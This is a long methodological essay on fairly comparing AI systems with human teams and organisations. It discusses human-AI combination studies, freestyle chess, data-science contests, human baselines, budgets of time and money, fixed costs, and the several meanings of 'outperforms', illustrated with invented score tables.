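On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did slightly better than either alone in creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. However, only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and chance could explain the gain. The difference between creation tasks and decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, was too large to be chance.

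Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks suit combinations of people and AI because the work can be divided. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three of the experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance. These three showed a gain on average, but the estimate was far too uncertain to be conclusive.

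Comparing the combination with the better of the two also introduces a small bias against the combination. Suppose that people and an AI would both average 70 over a very long test. On a short test, one might score 68 and the other 72, and the researchers would take 72 as the baseline. A combination that would also average 70 would then look worse than it is. This bias is small when one side is much better than the other, so it probably doesn't explain the large losses where the AI was clearly ahead.

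Most of the systems in those experiments were older than today's chatbots. In October 2026, the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier work. AI agents find new papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers, so the analysis can update automatically. The October version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

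Only 171 of its 1,955 results (9%) come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI. Other prominent findings have the same limitation. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, but that figure alone doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done without them. They also found that skill at solving problems alone is distinct from skill at solving them with AI, so a tester who picks people by their solo results may not get the strongest team once everyone has AI.

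In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, though this too is only a correlation, and explanations made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis.

Both analyses are limited as evidence about organisations because they studied people such as doctors, students and online workers. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the results don't establish how AI affects an organisation's performance. Unlike an individual in an experiment, an organisation can keep records of when the AI and its staff were right, and then write a rule about who decides which cases. For example, an insurer might find that its AI is more accurate than its staff on routine claims and forbid them to overrule it there. Such a rule would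 bring the insurer closer to the ideal in the argument from available tools, provided that staff follow it and managers update it when the AI changes.

### Freestyle chess

Chess has a longer history of people and machines competing as one unit. In 1997 Garry Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, and soon afterwards promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov's description of the entrants, who included groups of grandmasters with several computers each.

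*Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* gives Kasparov's account of the result. Teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a machine built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But the winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who beat grandmasters and teams with more computing power. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers to examine positions deeply, and concluded that a good process could make up for weaker players and machines.

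One tournament can't prove that, since the amateurs may also have been lucky. But it shows why the unit of comparison has to include the rules for working together. Someone who looked only at the players' ratings and the computers' speeds would have predicted a different winner.

The human contribution shrank as chess programs improved. This can happen even if people play as well as ever. Suppose a program makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 moves. A person supervising it corrects half of them but also replaces 2% of the good moves with mistakes. The person removes 25 mistakes and adds 19, so the team is slightly better than the program. Now suppose a newer program makes only 5 mistakes in 1,000 moves. The same person removes two or three and adds about 20, which makes the team far worse than the program alone.

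The person could avoid the damage by intervening less, but would then contribute less and less. A finding that people with AI beat AI alone may therefore not hold for AI systems newer than the one tested. If an organisation upgrades its AI but its procedures still require staff to overrule it as often as before, checks that used to help could start to do harm.

### AI-only entries in a data science competition

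AgentDS is a more recent contest in which people could use any AI tools they liked. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 challenges from six industries, such as predicting which patients will return to hospital or which insurance claims are fraudulent. In October 2025, 80 people in 29 teams competed for ten days. The researchers later ran AI systems on the same challenges and worked out where each would have ranked.

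| Entry | Overall score | Rank among 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best human team, with AI | 0.860 | 1 |
| MorphMind, an AI data analysis tool | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0.458 | 10 |
| Julius AI, another data analysis tool | 0.382 | 11 |
| Median human team, with AI | 0.156 | – |

All three AI tools used the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. The best teams did beat these AI entries, but nobody competed without AI, so the contest can't show that people with AI outperform people alone.

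Each AI tool also had only ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours for all 17, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge. More time might have helped the agents considerably, because they could run their code, study the results and try again. But the agents had a newer model than any available to the teams during the competition.

The ranks make the AI entries look stronger than they were. On each challenge, a competitor's score depends on its rank *r* among the *n* that submitted a solution:

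score = (*n* + 1 − *r*) / *n*

If ten teams submit, the best scores 1, the worst scores 0.1, and any team that skips the challenge scores 0. A team that always finished in the middle of those that submitted would average about 0.5. The median team scored 0.156, which suggests that many teams skipped most of the challenges. MorphMind's 0.510 placed it 9th of 29 overall, but only about average among the teams that attempted each challenge.

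Luo and colleagues designed the challenges to reward industry knowledge and penalise standard methods. They also hid useful information in images and documents, which the agents often failed to use. Several teams started with autonomous agents, then switched to guiding the AI themselves. Participants reported diagnosing what was wrong with a model and letting the AI write the fix, or rejecting complicated AI suggestions that had lowered their scores. These reports support the idea that people added something, at least with the models of late 2025, but they can't show how much.

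AgentDS also shows how hard it is to keep people out of the AI-only arm. In a separate test, the researchers gave each challenge to a model once and ran the program it wrote, making small repairs to the code when necessary. The repairs probably changed little, but an entry that would have crashed without them isn't strictly the work of AI alone.

### Which tools to allow

A tester can respond to the argument from available tools in three main ways.

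One option is to fix the organisation's tools at a particular date, as Genewein and colleagues do with the technology of 2010, so that AI systems from different years face the same opponent. But running such a test would mean restoring old software and finding staff who can still use it well. The cutoff also doesn't exclude all AI. Chess programs were already stronger than any person by 2010, so an organisation with that year's tools would still be superhuman at chess.

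A tester could instead bar the organisation from using the type of AI being tested. Staff might use simulations, databases and statistical software, but not language models. This isolates what language models add to existing methods, and a tester could do it with today's staff. But the rule is hard to enforce because many search engines and code editors now include language models. People who use AI every day may also perform worse without it than they did before they adopted it, which would make the AI look better by comparison. And beating an organisation that has given up some of its best tools is only weak evidence about how the AI compares with organisations as they now work.

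The remaining option is to test every competitor and report all the scores. Readers who see 60, 75 and 72 together can check which claims the scores support. This option loses the least information, and it can incorporate the other rules, since one arm of the trial could have tools from a fixed date or no language models. It also takes the most resources, because people can't attempt the same problem afresh in each arm, so the tester needs several comparable groups of people or sets of problems.

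Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose trials of AI research with three arms: people only, AI only, and people with AI. They want to set in advance the rules for how people and AI interact, such as whether people may review the AI's output, redirect the AI or take over part of the task. The trial should report each arm's score as well as the gaps between them.

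Those rules affect what a result means. If people mostly review the AI's work and the combined arm wins, their oversight is probably still useful, but the same win is not evidence about oversight if people and AI work on separate parts without interacting. Chan and colleagues also warn that results will vary with the skill of the people and the choice of tasks. Long, ambiguous problems favour collaboration, while well-defined ones that divide into parallel pieces favour AI alone. Human participants also change between trials, which makes it hard to track the gap over time. Skilled participants are expensive, but adding an AI-only arm costs very little where a test already has results from human experts.

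Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest adding a fourth arm by splitting the combined arm in two. In their design, software developers fix real problems in public software. In one combined arm, a person and an AI work together in real time. In the other, they take turns, for example with the AI drafting a solution that the person later edits. Using both arms could separate the value of the AI from the value of a particular way of using it, which a single combined arm can't do.

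Kulveit and colleagues want more tests of people working with AI because they think that tests of AI alone steer developers towards replacing workers. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* makes a similar case for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. Both arguments are about what developers should build. A joint score can't replace the AI-only arm in measuring whether AI outperforms organisations, because it doesn't show whether the people raised or lowered the score. Kulveit and colleagues would also keep testing AI alone, since those tests measure something different.

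Their design would also record how often people accept or override the AI's suggestions, and how often they are right to do so. That would test the weakest step in the argument from available tools. In the invented example, a tester could see whether the three points were lost because people overruled good answers or because of something else, such as time spent checking. An organisation could recover points lost to overruling by changing who decides, but to recover points lost to checking, it would have to check less and accept more risk of a rare, serious error.

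## Fielding the best organisation on equal terms

After deciding which tools an organisation may use, the tester has to find the best organisation. No league table ranks laboratories, agencies and firms by how well they solve problems. The tester can define the best organisation as the one that, on the evidence available before the test, should score highest on the stated range of problems within the stated budget.

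### Luck in picking a winner

A tester might instead give many organisations the same problems and call the top scorer the best. That usually sets the bar too high, because a top score reflects luck as well as skill. Imagine 100 laboratories that each attempt five problems. Ten are strong and solve any given problem with probability 0.8, while the other 90 are ordinary and succeed half the time. The expected number of perfect scores is:

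- 10 × 0.8^5 = 3.3 from strong laboratories
- 90 × 0.5^5 = 2.8 from ordinary laboratories

Nearly half of the perfect scores come from ordinary laboratories that got lucky. If the six or so laboratories with perfect scores attempted five new problems, they would average about 3.3 correct answers, even though none of them had become any worse. This is regression to the mean, in which an extreme result tends to be followed by one closer to the average. Even a strong laboratory would meet a bar of five out of five only a third of the time.

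The tester can avoid the problem by using one set of results to choose the organisation and a different set to measure it. A longer record also makes the choice more reliable. Over 50 problems, the strong laboratories would average 40 correct answers and the ordinary ones 25, so an ordinary laboratory would almost never score highest by luck.

The same effect has misled testers of AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Training times vary by chance, so the fastest time an agent recorded was partly luck. When METR retimed the agents' programs, the gains shrank, and those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared.

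*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 AI models eight attempts at each of 26 engineering tasks. For the seven strongest models, counting only the best attempt at each task added 14 to 18 points out of 100. But an engineer who needs a working design can't wait for the final marks before choosing one, so the researchers also picked the attempt that did best on practice cases, which the agents had been able to see. On average, this kept about half of the gain.

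Separate evidence helps identify the best organisation only if it resembles the test. In one task, on detecting faults in unfamiliar machines, every attempt scored perfectly on the practice data, so the practice scores were useless for choosing among them. Similarly, if every hospital on a shortlist has a good safety record, those records may not help predict which hospital would best handle a new disease.

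Picking the best human result after the event makes the test harder for the AI. If the AI still wins, it has done more than it needed to, but if it loses, the human result may just have been lucky. The choice can matter even with only two people per task. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an AI agent trailed the better of the two on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead when every human attempt counted. The agent's score was also an average of three successful attempts, which overstates the performance of an agent that sometimes fails.

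A related mistake is to compare the AI with the best human result on each problem separately. If one laboratory does best on chemistry and another on statistics, no single organisation achieved the combined record. A tester who can't settle on one organisation could name several in advance and report all their results. An AI that outscored all of them would have beaten the best one, whichever that was.

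### Practised teams, strangers and averages

Most human baselines come from people working alone rather than from organisations. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved when a system working alone surpasses a human baseline. The table lists the kinds of human opponent a tester might use, each of which supports a different claim.

| Human side | What the score includes | What an AI win would show |
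|---|---|---|
| Average of people who worked separately | Individual skill | The AI beats a typical person in the sample |
| Best of people who worked separately | Individual skill and several tries | The AI beats the ablest or luckiest person in the sample |
| Strangers assembled for the test | Discussion and some division of labour | The AI beats a new team |
| A practised team | Shared routines and knowledge of who is good at what | The AI beats that team |
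| A whole organisation | Records, equipment, authority and specialists elsewhere in the building | The AI beats that organisation on those problems |

A newly assembled team spends part of the test learning things that a practised team already knows. One prolific contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that their first record took about 70 hours, most of which they spent learning the program and the submission process. Their latest took about ten minutes, though they called it unrepresentative. In a 40-hour test, a new team might still be learning when time runs out, and an AI could beat it without being better than people who do the work every day.

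Getting a practised team to take part is difficult because the organisations most worth testing tend to be busy. One that agrees may send the staff it can most easily spare. A tester should ask for the people who would handle the problem for a paying customer, and record who took part.

### What a sound human baseline needs

Wei and colleagues titled their 2025 position paper *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*. Many evaluations still lack them. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without reporting how many people it was based on. Only one mentioned a time limit for the people.

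The conditions people are tested under can decide whether AI systems outperform them. Kang and colleagues asked 153 people questions about images under several conditions. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 67% of the time. When they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, they were right 81% of the time. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored higher than people did in the first condition, but six scored higher than people did in the second.

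A sound baseline has to cover at least the following:

- Recruitment. The participants need the skills that the claim is about. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI can reproduce machine learning papers, used eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field. They had to pass a technical test, and each worked on papers they felt confident about.
- Sample size. With two people per task, as in AppSci-Bench, one bad day can change the result. For an organisation, the size of the staff is not the sample size, because 500 people who work together still produce one answer per problem. Measuring one organisation precisely takes more problems, and a claim about organisations in general takes more organisations.
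- Training. People need time to learn the rules and equipment, and perhaps to refresh their knowledge of the subject.
- Pay. Participants need a reason to do well as well as a reason to turn up. In an organisation, the reward also has to reach the people who do the work, since a fee paid to the company may not motivate its engineers.
- The same task. Both sides should get the same problems, instructions and scoring. When Kang and colleagues switched from two possible answers to the original two to five, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points.
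- Reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, how the testers recruited them, the conditions, and every difference between the human test and the AI's. Testers must also justify using a different summary for each side, such as the best human score and the average AI score.

Having people take the test can also expose faults in it. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of tasks from consulting, banking and law, experts who hadn't written the tasks worked through 96 of them from scratch and found minor problems in 10%. They averaged 1.37 hours per task, compared with an estimated 1.70, so relying on the estimates would have made people look slower than they are.

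Organisations also need to be allowed their normal tools. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which sets out how to compare engineering workflows, warns testers not to switch off ordinary features of the human workflow just to make the AI look better. Testers can also remove such features by accident. On one question in HumanVQA, 13 of 14 models of one type found the answer, but no more than two in five people did under any condition. Kang and colleagues suspect that the detail was too small to see on a screen of fixed size, where people could not zoom in as they would at work.

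An organisation also has to be free to divide the work. If a tester gives every employee the same question, the specialists waste time on parts they would normally pass to someone else. Managers should choose who takes part and how to split the problem, as they would for any other project.

Finally, a large firm might need two days to find the right people and get approval, so a one-day test would measure only how quickly it starts. That delay matters if the claim is about emergencies. For other claims, the tester can record when the organisation received the problem, when work began and when it finished, so readers can see how much of the total time was delay.

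### Five parts of the budget

"The same budget" can mean at least five things, and giving both sides the same amount of one often gives them different amounts of another.

Calendar time is the simplest to measure, but in a week a person might work 40 hours while an AI system that runs without a break works 168. An organisation can make up the difference by adding people, since 100 staff supply 4,000 working hours a week, but only if the problem can be divided among them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of skill at planning AI experiments, makes the same distinction for computers. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while extra machines only allow more experiments in each round.

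Measuring time in working hours avoids counting nights and weekends, but it can hide how long a task took overall. In PaperBench, people worked part-time over as much as four weeks and logged their hours, including those when their computers ran experiments unattended. They competed against OpenAI's o1, which ran for 36 hours. On a graph of hours worked, the two sides appear to move at the same pace, although the people took far longer by the calendar. AI systems also have no obvious equivalent of a working hour. Ten copies running for an hour might count as one hour or ten, so testers often count tokens instead.

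Money provides a single unit for salaries, software licences, computing and experiments. METR prefers it for AI research because a laboratory has to choose between spending on people and spending on agents. The tester has to include every cost, since experiments made up 70–90% of the total in most of METR's NanoGPT runs and the AI model made up the rest. A dollar comparison also depends on prices, so a price cut would change the result without making any model better. In OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra used 89 million tokens per attempt and cost $235, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 211 million and cost $105.

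Information means the documents, data and people each side can consult. An established company may have decades of private records about similar problems. Giving the AI those records tests which side uses the same knowledge better, while withholding them tests whether the AI can overcome the company's advantage. The second test may be closer to how the two would compete in practice. AI models can also have an unfair advantage if their training data included the solutions. METR encountered this problem when it started some agents from an older NanoGPT record, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret to prevent it.

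A side with more attempts has more chances to be lucky. PaperBench collected three human attempts at each paper, continued only the leading one after the first week, and used the best as its expert score, but it averaged o1's runs. Extra attempts also use time that could go into one longer attempt. Cole and colleagues tested this trade-off on five tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. One full-length run beat two half-length runs by an average of 5.7 points, even though the models could submit whichever of the two had done better on the practice cases. A fair rule would give both sides the same number of final submissions and make them choose what to submit before they see the scores.

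Both sides should also know their budget from the start, as METR (2026) recommends in a review of ways to measure AI ability, because people plan a day's work differently from a week's. The effect on an AI can be large. When Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, its score rose by 14 points. Most of the eight-hour runs ended within four hours, so the model evidently approached the job differently because it expected to have longer.

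An AI may not use all of a generous budget. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents each finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. One stopped seven hours before its deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. The organisation might stop early too, for example if its staff have other customers. A tester should therefore report each side's budget and how much of it was spent.

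### Why the leader changes with the budget

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, made it widely known that comparisons between AI systems and humans can depend on how much time they are given. It set AI agents and human experts the same open-ended tasks in machine learning research. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI with 32 hours. Reporting only one of these results would have misled readers about how the two compared at the other time limit.

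*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how each expert had eight hours and instructions to score as high as possible. The experts could also use AI tools. The 32-hour figure is the total for separate attempts, of which the best counts, so it comes from something like a nominal group, whose members never worked together. An organisation that spent the same hours might have done better, because later work could build on earlier work, or worse, because of process loss.

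PaperBench found a similar pattern. On a subset of its papers, o1 was ahead in the early hours but made little progress after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading, and overtook o1 after 24 hours.

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, suggests this is because agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to be unable to do it at all. On a large problem, an agent quickly finishes the parts it can do and then gets stuck, while people keep making progress. METR compares this to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the low branches, hiring it for a second day won't double the harvest, because it has already picked most of the apples it can reach.

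METR measures an agent's ability by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with it. For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, stayed ahead of that rate up to a budget of about $3,300. This horizon depends heavily on the human rate, which is uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates of how long other people had worked. The horizon would be only $120 if a 1% gain cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

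Newer results suggest that the crossing point can move beyond the end of the test. In TasteVal, from October 2026, a person or an AI model decides which experiments to run on eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent carries them out. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one high-end processor, within 120 hours of elapsed time. The humans were 24 experts with relevant research experience, whom Jaffe and Sherburn paid to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in planning, and the best attempt became the baseline.

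Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), typically needing less than half as much processor time to reach the same score. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Luck probably favoured the human side, because the baseline was the best of several human attempts, while the model's result was an average.

TasteVal still provides little evidence about organisations, because the experts worked alone and both they and the AI had quick, reliable scores showing whether each experiment had helped. When the researchers hid the scoring method from an older model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks, its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the tasks with the scoring method hidden. But organisations often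 have to work without a reliable score, so their advantage may lie in problems that TasteVal leaves out.

AI systems now overtake one another in the same way. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested agents on scientific programming tasks for up to an hour. After ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra had solved 50% of the tasks and Claude Fable 26%, but Fable took the lead at about 31 minutes. In OWE-Bench, Astra led with up to an eighth of the full time, Fable 5.2 drew level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points with the full time. Each doubling of the time raised the Claude models' scores by more than the previous one, from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. The early plateau that held back o1 is therefore not a permanent feature of AI, and a tester who measures only short runs could now underestimate an AI system instead of overestimating it.

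### Equal time and equal cost

The choice between time and money can reverse a result even when neither side ever gets stuck. Take an organisation that puts 20 people on a problem at $80 an hour each, or $1,600 an hour in total, and an AI system that costs $100 an hour. Their scores after *t* hours are:

organisation's score = 20 × √*t*

AI system's score = 10 × √*t*

Each side's score grows with the square root of time, so doubling it takes four times as long. The curves are invented to make the comparison easy to follow.

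| Rule | Organisation | AI system | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours each | 80 points for $25,600 | 40 points for $1,600 | Organisation, two to one |
| $25,600 each | 80 points in 16 hours | 160 points in 256 hours | AI system, two to one |

Both results follow from the same two curves. Someone who needs an answer tomorrow is better off hiring the organisation, while someone with a fixed grant and no deadline is better off using the AI. Whether the AI outperforms the organisation therefore depends on whether time or money is the constraint.

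The AI's owner could try to meet the deadline by running 16 copies for 16 hours, which would cost the same $25,600. If the copies could divide the problem perfectly, they might together score 160, the same as one copy working for 256 hours. If each copy made its own attempt and scored 40, the best score would still be 40.

Fixing the score and comparing the time and money each side needs to reach it is often more informative. METR lists this among its measures, along with the score at a fixed budget and the budget at which the curves cross. Here, the organisation reaches 80 points in 16 hours for $25,600, and the AI reaches the same score in 64 hours for $6,400. The AI is four times slower and four times cheaper, which is what both customers need to know. The best report would plot each side's full curve of score against hours and against dollars, but drawing the human curve requires an organisation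 to submit work at several points or take on several comparable problems.

### Whether to count training and education

The costs so far cover only the work on the problem. They exclude what was already spent on training the AI model and educating the staff. These are fixed costs, which stay the same however many problems each side solves.

The case for leaving out the costs of training a model or educating an engineer is that the money has already been spent. Only the extra cost of each option should affect a company's choice of who handles its next problem. Many users also share the same model, just as an engineer's education serves every project in a career. METR's human rate for NanoGPT leaves out such costs. One contributor estimated spending about 500 hours over a year thinking about and discussing ideas. Spread over their 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the average of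 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the records they discussed in detail.

The case for counting fixed costs is that neither side could solve anything without incurring them. A government choosing between a new AI model and a new research institute hasn't spent the money yet, so the full cost matters for its decision. Leaving out fixed costs also favours whichever side did more of its work in advance. A developer could spend millions training a model on one narrow kind of problem, then report that it solves such problems for a few dollars.

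How much the fixed costs matter depends on how widely each side spreads them. In the invented example, suppose that training the AI cost $100 million and that each employee's education cost $200,000, spread over a career of 80,000 working hours. Education then adds $2.50 an hour per person, or $50 an hour for the team. If customers use the AI for a total of 10 million hours, training adds $10 an hour. If it is a specialised model that runs for only 10,000 hours, training adds $10,000 an hour. With a budget of $25,600 each, the scores become:

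| Costs counted | Organisation | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the problem only | 80 | 160 |
| Fixed costs too, with the AI in wide use | 79 | 153 |
| Fixed costs too, with the AI in narrow use | 79 | 16 |

Counting fixed costs barely changes the result for a widely used model but reverses it for a specialised one. The calculation also depends on a forecast of how long people will use the model, which a tester can't check during the test. There is also no natural point at which to start counting, because the organisation relies on centuries of research that it never paid for, and the AI learned from much of the same research.

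In practice, a tester can still separate general preparation from preparation for the problem at hand. The reading that Jaffe and Sherburn's experts did for their tasks belongs in the budget, and so does any training a developer gives a model specifically for the test. The experts' general education and the model's general training can go in a separate estimate, which a buyer can ignore and a government planning what to build can add to the budget.

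## What would count as outperforming

After a tester has chosen an organisation and set a budget, someone must still decide what result would count as a win. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or skill at learning new things. Economic definitions required evidence about jobs that the claim didn't supply. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so other judges might reach different verdicts, but whether the claim holds clearly depends on the definition.

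### Five meanings of "outperforms"

Suppose an organisation and three AI systems attempt five problems, each from a different category. The scores are invented, and 60 or more out of 100 counts as solving the problem.

| Problem | Organisation | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layout | 70 | 75 | 65 | 71 |
| Drug trial plan | 70 | 75 | 65 | 71 |
| Flood defence | 70 | 75 | 65 | 71 |
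| Tax dispute | 70 | 20 | 65 | 71 |
| New battery | 20 | 25 | 90 | 21 |
| Average | 60 | 54 | 70 | 61 |

Whether each system outperforms the organisation depends on the meaning:

| Meaning | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a higher average | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wins most problems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wins in every category | No | No | Yes |
| Never trails by more than 10 points | No | Yes | Yes |
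| Solves something the organisation can't | No | Yes | No |

System A beats the organisation on four of the five problems, but its failure on the tax dispute pulls its average below the organisation's. System B loses narrowly on four problems and is the only competitor that can design the battery. System C passes four of the five tests, but few customers would notice its one-point lead. A company that wants to replace its staff might care most about avoiding severe failures like System A's, while a battery maker should choose System B.

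When scores are averaged across tasks, a few unusually large wins can dominate the result. Averaging also treats ten points as meaning the same thing on every task. Many AI leaderboards avoid both problems by using the mean win rate, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) defines as the share of competitors that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. However, this measure counts a one-point win as much as a 70-point win.

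Rankings cause trouble of their own when there are three or more competitors. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked at how some older language models did on a test of formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Seconds taken (lower is better) | Length of output in bytes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
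| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so none is the overall winner. Cycles like this appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects checked. The same could happen when a tester compares an AI system and two organisations on quality, time and cost.

Averaging each model's ranks prevents circular rankings, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but adding another model can then change the order of the existing ones. When Gordienko and colleagues added a 16th model to a history test, Claude 3 Opus fell from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model's results had changed.

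The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid every such problem. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall order and also meet these conditions:

- If every measure puts X above Y, so does the overall order.
- No single measure always decides the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the measures rank those two.

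Real measures may be orderly enough to avoid the problem. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues tested, the rankings fitted a pattern that rules out circles in all 57 subjects. A tester can also avoid the problem by comparing the AI with one organisation at a time. If the AI beats each of them, it doesn't matter how the organisations rank against one another.

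### Stating and sampling the range of problems

The mix of problems can decide the winner even when the scores on each kind of problem stay the same. In the invented example, System B is 5 points behind on four kinds of problem and 70 points ahead on batteries. It has the higher average only if batteries make up more than one problem in 15. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence" for a similar reason. It argues that no standard mix of tasks exists, and that people are good at some mixes and bad at others, such as large-scale arithmetic.

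A tester therefore has to state the range of problems before seeing any results, and sample from it. For a patent office, the range could be every application it received last year, and a random draw of 200 would represent its ordinary work. A sample chosen for convenience could favour either side. Existing AI benchmarks would be a poor source, since Barres and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the prominent ones claim to test any of the difficulties of working in an organisation.

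Problem-solving is so broad that there is no list of tasks to draw from, so researchers have tried to map the possible tasks. The best-known map is the circumplex that psychologist Joseph McGrath published in 1984. AcaWiki's *Typology of tasks* summarises it as a circle with four quadrants, each divided into two types of task. One axis runs from cooperation to conflict and the other from thinking to physical action.

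| Quadrant | Types of task |
|---|---|
| Generate | Making plans; producing ideas |
| Choose | Finding a correct answer; deciding when no answer is correct |
| Negotiate | Resolving different viewpoints; resolving different interests |
| Execute | Winning contests; performing to a standard |

*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* describes how Woolley and colleagues took at least one task from each quadrant for their 2010 tests of collective intelligence. Rowe and colleagues criticised tests of this kind because researchers mostly used their own judgement to decide which tasks fitted each quadrant. One task per quadrant is also a very small sample. If an AI loses at the only negotiation task, it could be worse at negotiation in general or only at that task.

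The Task Space, a project by Xinlan Emily Hu, Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues, replaces the types with measurements. The team collected 102 tasks from published experiments and described each by 24 features, such as whether it has a correct answer and whether people can usefully divide it. For 23 of the features, online workers answered yes-or-no questions or gave ratings, and the researchers averaged about 23 responses per task into a number from 0 to 1. The numbers place every task in a 24-dimensional space, where tasks that differ more are farther apart. A crossword and an algebra problem, which McGrath's scheme puts in the same type, can therefore be some distance apart.

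The researchers also tested the map with the group experiment on 20 of these tasks. They used results from 15 to predict how far groups would beat the best individual on the other five. According to *The Task Space*, the typical error was 0.28 with all 24 features and 0.37 with McGrath's types, which did no better than ignoring the task. The most useful feature was whether people can show that an answer is correct. This helps explain why groups did well at constructing words, which anyone can check, but not at writing advertisements.

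Five tasks are a small test, and all 102 tasks in the map come from laboratories. Hu and colleagues expect that extending the map to real organisations, where tasks belong to long projects and conditions change, will require a new definition of a task.

According to the project's website at the University of Pennsylvania, researchers can choose tasks from the map that are as different as possible, choose a cluster of similar ones, or use each result to choose the next task. Choosing very different tasks suits a claim that AI outperforms organisations in general, because it makes gaps in the AI's abilities easier to find. But an average over such tasks doesn't estimate how the AI would do on an organisation's usual workload, which may consist mostly of a few kinds of task.

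### What uneven abilities do to an average

AI systems are often excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that such a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because people can't tell in advance where it will fail.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much the type of average matters. GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI ranged from 100% for mathematics to 0% for storing long-term memories. Fourati combined the same ten scores in different ways:

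| Type of average | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the scores and divide by ten) | 58% |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the tenth root) | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (which low scores pull down most) | 0% |

The arithmetic mean lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, while the other two penalise imbalance. If a successor scored 30% for storing memories and everything else stayed the same, the arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but the geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

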